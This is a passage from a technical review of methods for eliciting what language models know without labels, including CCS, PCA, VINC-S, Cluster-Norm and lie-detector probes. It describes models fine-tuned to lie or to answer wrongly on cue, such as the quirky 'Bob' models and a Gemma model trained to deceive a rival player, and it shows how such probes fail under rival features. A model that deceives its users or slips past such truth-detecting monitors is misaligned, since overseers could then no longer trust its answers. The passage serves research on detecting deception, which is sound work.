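Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that coherence could favour a conspiracy theory. They argue that most false but coherent sets of beliefs contradict the text the model learned from, which lowers their coherence. For the search to succeed, they require the true answers to be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model; otherwise, it may settle on a coherent falsehood. That condition seems too weak for a search without labels, because such a search looks for the most coherent set, and a false set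 can be more coherent than the true one even when the true one is more coherent than average. Qiu and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether the available signals identify a single best set of answers.

In one of their experiments, coherence favoured a persona. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds, the model rewrote its answers in light of one another. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call the setup lightly cherry-picked, and they measured style rather than accuracy. But a search that can make all the answers sound like one speaker might also make them express that speaker's beliefs.

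Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to draw out superhuman knowledge, because some false human beliefs are consistent and salient. Canavan and colleagues found that most methods they tested on current models, including bootstrapped prompting, followed the most salient feature in the data even when the prompt specified another.

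## Extra constraints and harder tests: paraphrases, clusters and easy labels (2023–2026)

Negating a statement reverses its truth value, but rewording it should not. In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere began work on a method that uses both properties, named VINC-S after its four terms: variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Each claim appears in several paraphrases, so the search has many views of it instead of two.

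### Paraphrases as further views

As before, let *A* and *B* be the readings of a claim's "Yes" and "No" texts along a direction *w* of length 1. Let *Ā* and *B̄* be the averages of those readings over the claim's paraphrases. VINC-S chooses *w* to maximise

α[Var(*Ā*) + Var(*B̄*)] − β(*V*⁺ + *V*⁻) − 2γCov(*Ā*, *B̄*) + σ*D*

*V*⁺ and *V*⁻ measure how much the "Yes" and "No" readings vary among paraphrases of the same claim. *D* is large when the average readings for statements labelled true and false are far apart. The researcher sets the four weights α, β, γ and σ, and can leave out labels by setting σ to zero. With only the variance and covariance terms, in equal proportions, the method is PCA on the differences within pairs. The solution is an eigenvector, so its sign is still ambiguous, and the team used labels to choose it.

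The invariance term penalizes directions competing with truth if they depend on wording. Suppose half the paraphrases of each claim end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". A direction for the product of that word and the answer then gives +1 on half of a claim's "Yes" texts and −1 on the other half. These values average zero, so the direction gains nothing from the variance and covariance terms, and it loses 2β because the values vary among paraphrases. Rewording a claim doesn't change its value along a direction for common belief, so that direction gains 2α + 2γ and loses nothing, exactly as a truth direction would.

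### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

To test the method, the EleutherAI team needed models that give a wrong answer despite having learned the right one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues had built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets. The quirky models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

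The main test trains a probe on Alice's easiest questions and scores it on Bob's hardest ones. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's simple, honest answers but not its difficult, dishonest ones. The correct answer and the model's output differ only on Bob's questions, so a probe that fits one on Alice's questions also fits the other.

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained and tested on Alice's had 0.87. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of this gap each probe closed. The best supervised probe closed 75%. CCS and PCA each closed 54% when they used only Alice's easy questions, but with all the questions CCS closed 15% and PCA 36%. The drop undermines the main reason for searching without labels. One possible reason for the drop is that what Bob would answer also reverses within each contrast pair, so adding his questions introduces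 a second feature that the search could find instead.

The one advantage of the label-free probes was that they rarely switched to predicting the model's output, as supervised probes sometimes did in later layers, and that their performance on Alice's questions was a good guide to how they did on Bob's.

Varied wording also weakened both CCS and PCA. With Mistral 7B, mixing question formats at random reduced the share of the gap that CCS closed from 67% to −1%, and PCA's share from 59% to 6%. Ending every prompt with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", raised the shares to 52% for CCS and 64% for PCA. A term that discounts differences in wording therefore seemed likely to help.

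The gains from VINC-S were small. The EleutherAI team tried many combinations of weights. With the standard closing question, the best settings reached a transfer AUROC of 0.648, averaged over all layers, compared with 0.630 for the labelled term alone and 0.611 for PCA. The best settings all included variance and left out negation consistency. This fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that the consistency loss contributes little to CCS, although here negation consistency made the probes worse on average.

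Paraphrase invariance seemed to help slightly at most. When the team chose a promising layer for each probe instead of averaging over layers, almost any weights worked as long as they included variance. The team had expected variance to be useless because they saw no principled reason to include it. They judged the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful. The test may have been somewhat unfair to VINC-S, since the method reads activations from texts with an answer appended, and the quirky models were not fine-tuned on such texts. Even so, the results give no good reason to prefer VINC-S to a simpler probe.

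### Removing a rival before the search

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, kept the existing search methods and changed how they prepared the activations. Burns and colleagues subtract one average from all the "Yes" texts and another from all the "No" texts. Cluster-Norm does this separately within groups of similar questions:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair.
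2. Use a clustering algorithm to group pairs whose averages are similar.
3. In each group, subtract the average "Yes" activations from the "Yes" texts and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Train CCS or PCA on the results.

This can remove the rival feature in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, which was the product of the added word and the label. In a group that contains only "Banana" reviews, that product depends only on the label, so subtracting the averages removes it. Truth is the product of the review's sentiment and the label, so it remains as long as each group contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

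Averaging the two texts in a pair is meant to keep the clusters from following truth. Truth is +1 for one text and −1 for the other, so it cancels, but the review's sentiment is the same in both and doesn't cancel. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, every "positive" text in the favourable group would be true, and step 3 would remove truth along with the label. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the pair averages must contain no information about the answer, and say this seems to hold in practice. The method therefore still depends on salience, since it works when the rival feature divides the questions into clusters and the correct answer does not.

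They tested it on Mistral-7B with prompts modelled on the 2023 distractor experiments. The last three rows use claims that invite misconceptions. One uses a plain prompt, one includes an instruction to take each claim literally, and one addresses that instruction to a professor.

| Accuracy (%) | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | PCA | PCA with Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
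| Random word added | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Literal instruction | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Professor's instruction | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Cluster-Norm recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the random word and also helped on five other models. In the test with Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but barely changed PCA. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiment in which Alice misclassifies companies, because ordinary CCS already did well on all three models they tried.

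Cluster-Norm did not change the effect of the instructions, and its creators don't claim that it can separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. A supervised probe was 81% accurate with every prompt, so the plain prompt's activations contained the answers just as clearly as the others. The instruction seems to have made the answers easier to find without labels, which helps with a question that Farquhar and colleagues left open. This evidence comes from a different model and dataset, however, so it may not explain their original result.

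### Checking a probe against negated statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* checks a finished CCS probe instead of changing the search. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) paired harmful statements, such as a claim that one group of people is inferior, with safe ones. Some safe statements negate the harmful ones, and others express a different view of the same subject. Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four texts per pair.

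Their contradiction index measures how far a probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

p(safe, "Yes") × p(harmful, "Yes") + p(safe, "No") × p(harmful, "No")

For probabilities of 0.92, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.86, in the order of the formula, the index is about 0.20. A second measure, polar consistency, compares accepting the safe statement with rejecting the harmful one. It is near zero when the two probabilities match, and negative when the probe prefers the safe statement in the "Yes" texts but not in the "No" texts.

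As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. Switching between the two kinds of pair changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes were therefore responding to the negation, not just to an extra word.

These checks still can't identify truth. A probe that only detects "not", like those Levinstein and Herrmann found, can score a perfect zero on both contradiction index and polar consistency when the paired statements differ only by that word. Only its accuracy would reveal the problem, because "not" appears in about half of both the harmful and the safe statements, but measuring accuracy requires labels. A probe for social acceptability could pass even an accuracy test, because the labels mark statements as safe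 or harmful, not as true or false.

### Rivals that nobody had to plant

Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on rivals that resemble known failings of language models. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models and compared several ways of getting an answer:

- prompting with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with examples labelled by bootstrapping;
- CCS, PCA and random probes;
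- an "easy-to-hard" probe, trained with labels on statements about which of two numbers is larger;
- new combinations of these probes.

Prompts and probes that used the correct labels showed what was possible.

The first task gave the 8-billion-parameter model two solutions to a school maths problem and asked whether the first was more correct. Canavan and colleagues then added one of three features, each favouring a solution chosen at random: a statement that a professor had reached the same answer, extra punctuation in one solution, or the past or future tense in one solution. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Punctuation usually changed it by less than five points and tense by less than two. They also tried Cluster-Norm against the professor's opinion, but it did not appreciably improve the results. Perhaps the pairs did not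 form clusters according to which solution the professor favoured.

Two other datasets already contained a rival label. One consists of political statements labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method followed political leaning. When it asked about factual correctness, every kind of method except an ensemble of PCA directions still followed political leaning more closely.

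The other dataset consists of comments from news sites. With a prompt about whether a comment was sexually explicit, the predictions of every label-free or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Toxicity is a property of the comments themselves, unlike Alice's opinion in the earlier experiments. A user might not notice the substitution, since many of the flagged comments would look objectionable.

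Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly follow salience. But they infer which feature is more salient from which one the methods find, so salience describes the failure more than it helps predict it. A user with an unfamiliar dataset would still not know which feature the methods would find.

### Missing classes and questions without answers

Subtracting the averages weakens the truth signal when most examples have the same correct answer. This is common in practice; malicious code, for example, is rare. Canavan and colleagues therefore varied the proportion of correct solutions in a set of maths problems from 0% to 100%.

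When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did as well as on balanced data, or better. This is surprising because "True" is then the wrong answer in every pair, so if the activations tracked correctness perfectly, subtracting the averages would remove that signal completely.

The probe may have been tracking the model's judgement, which still varied. A model of this size probably mistakes some wrong solutions for correct ones, and subtracting an average would not remove that variation. But the model should also doubt some correct solutions, so this explanation doesn't show why the opposite case went badly.

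The test on computer commands was closer to a real application. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, and the malicious sequences downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, although its labels came only from comparisons of numbers. With the smaller model it scored 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

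Even balanced data gave poor results here. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to other salient features, such as length. The data was also flawed, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A method could therefore have gained accuracy by recognising that model's style.

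The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the variance in the scores that came from the maths:

½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*G − *μ*P)²]

*G* and *P* are the scores for maths and politics, and *μ*G and *μ*P are their averages. The share is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and 90% if they have the same average but the maths scores have nine times the variance. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method had a share above 60%.

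The methods failed in different ways. Some purely unsupervised probes learned to separate maths from politics, which lowers the share because the two averages move apart. Bootstrapped prompting classed all the politically liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe did better when its training included a target of 0.5 for political opinions, so the model's activations distinguished the two kinds of question. CCS has no such target, and its confidence loss rewards a definite answer even to questions that don't have one.

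### What easy labels can rule out

Agreement alone doesn't determine which direction a probe finds, but labels from an easy task could help. A probe that follows only political leaning would do no better than chance on number comparisons, such as whether 61 is larger than 54. A few labelled comparisons would rule out that direction and also fix the probe's sign. CCS could then use the unlabelled hard questions to find a direction that is relevant to them. Canavan and colleagues tried this by training a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and the supervised loss on the easy one.

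Labels from an easy task can rule out a rival on its own without ruling out a mixture of that rival and truth. Suppose a direction's reading is the sum of a truth signal, which is +1 or −1, and a political signal, which is +3 or −3 on political statements and 0 on number comparisons. On the comparisons, the reading is +1 or −1 and matches every label. On political statements, the reading is 4, 2, −2 or −4, and its sign always matches the political signal. The easy labels don't penalise the political signal because it is 0 on the comparisons, and it lowers the CCS loss by making the readings on political statements larger.

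Choosing among separate directions could avoid such mixtures. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes from either random or leading PCA directions, and weighted their scores in one of two ways. The first, which used no labels, added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the current ensemble on most examples. This makes their signs agree, but the ensemble will still follow a rival feature if most of the probes do.

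The second way gave more weight to probes that did well on the number comparisons. Each weight is proportional to exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1], so a perfect probe gets about 148 times the weight of one at chance. But if one of 128 probes were perfect and the rest were at chance, the perfect one would get only 54% of the total weight, leaving the others with considerable influence, especially any with large readings. Rescaling the probes to give their scores equal variance should have reduced this influence, but the results got worse when the researchers tried it on the maths problems with a professor's opinion.

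No method did well on all the challenges. The PCA ensembles were the only methods that tracked factual correctness more than politics, but they did not solve the problem of toxicity and explicitness. Combining CCS with easy labels helped in some tests but not others.

### When easy labels fit more than one feature

Two papers from September 2026 examine what happens when another feature agrees with truth on every labelled example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing. In the experiment, a prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival player. On the ally's questions, the true bit is always the answer the model should give, so a probe trained on those questions could be tracking either.

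The two interpretations lead to opposite predictions about the rival player's questions. The true bit and the prescribed answer are exact opposites on these questions, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the true bit must have an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied on all of the rival player's questions. At the final layer, probes trained on the ally's questions and tested on the rival's had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of question scored 1.000 for the true bit, so the near-zero score did not mean that the model had erased or hidden the information.

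Ordinary validation on easy examples would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on new questions from the ally, but on the same questions from the rival, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Jayabahu's successful probes also had twice as many training examples, some with labels for the model's lies, and a real user may not have such labels. Since the prompt states the bit, the probes may have detected a copy of it instead of the model's own judgement.

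Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show that people can sometimes create the missing disagreements using easy questions. They tested supervised probes on three sets of questions in which a rival points away from truth:

- **Likelihood:** worked examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **A persona's belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
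- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new one on elementary facts, such as the locations of cities, and on questions the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. They labelled each answer by whether it was correct, so the probe could not do well by detecting whether the model had followed instructions. The table compares this probe with an earlier kind trained on similar facts without those questions, both on Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows results on true and false answers to questions put to characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, with the same character description before both answers.

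| AUROC | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance | Answers in character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy facts only | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Easy facts and instructed wrong answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

The improvement in the first three columns is expected, because the researchers designed the training data to separate truth from these rivals. The last column is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. But on Gemma 4, an earlier probe that relies on asking the model whether it has just lied was nearly perfect on the first three tests, yet its AUROC on the answers in character was only 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other rivals still to be found.

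Adding labelled disagreements can exclude any rival that people can recognise and contradict on questions they understand. It can separate truth from a popular misconception if the labeller knows better, but not from the labeller's own beliefs. To deal with that rival, Burns proposed searching questions on which people have no opinion. A search could combine such questions with easy labels, but Canavan and colleagues did not test this. Their hard tasks all had either answers that people already knew or no factual answer.
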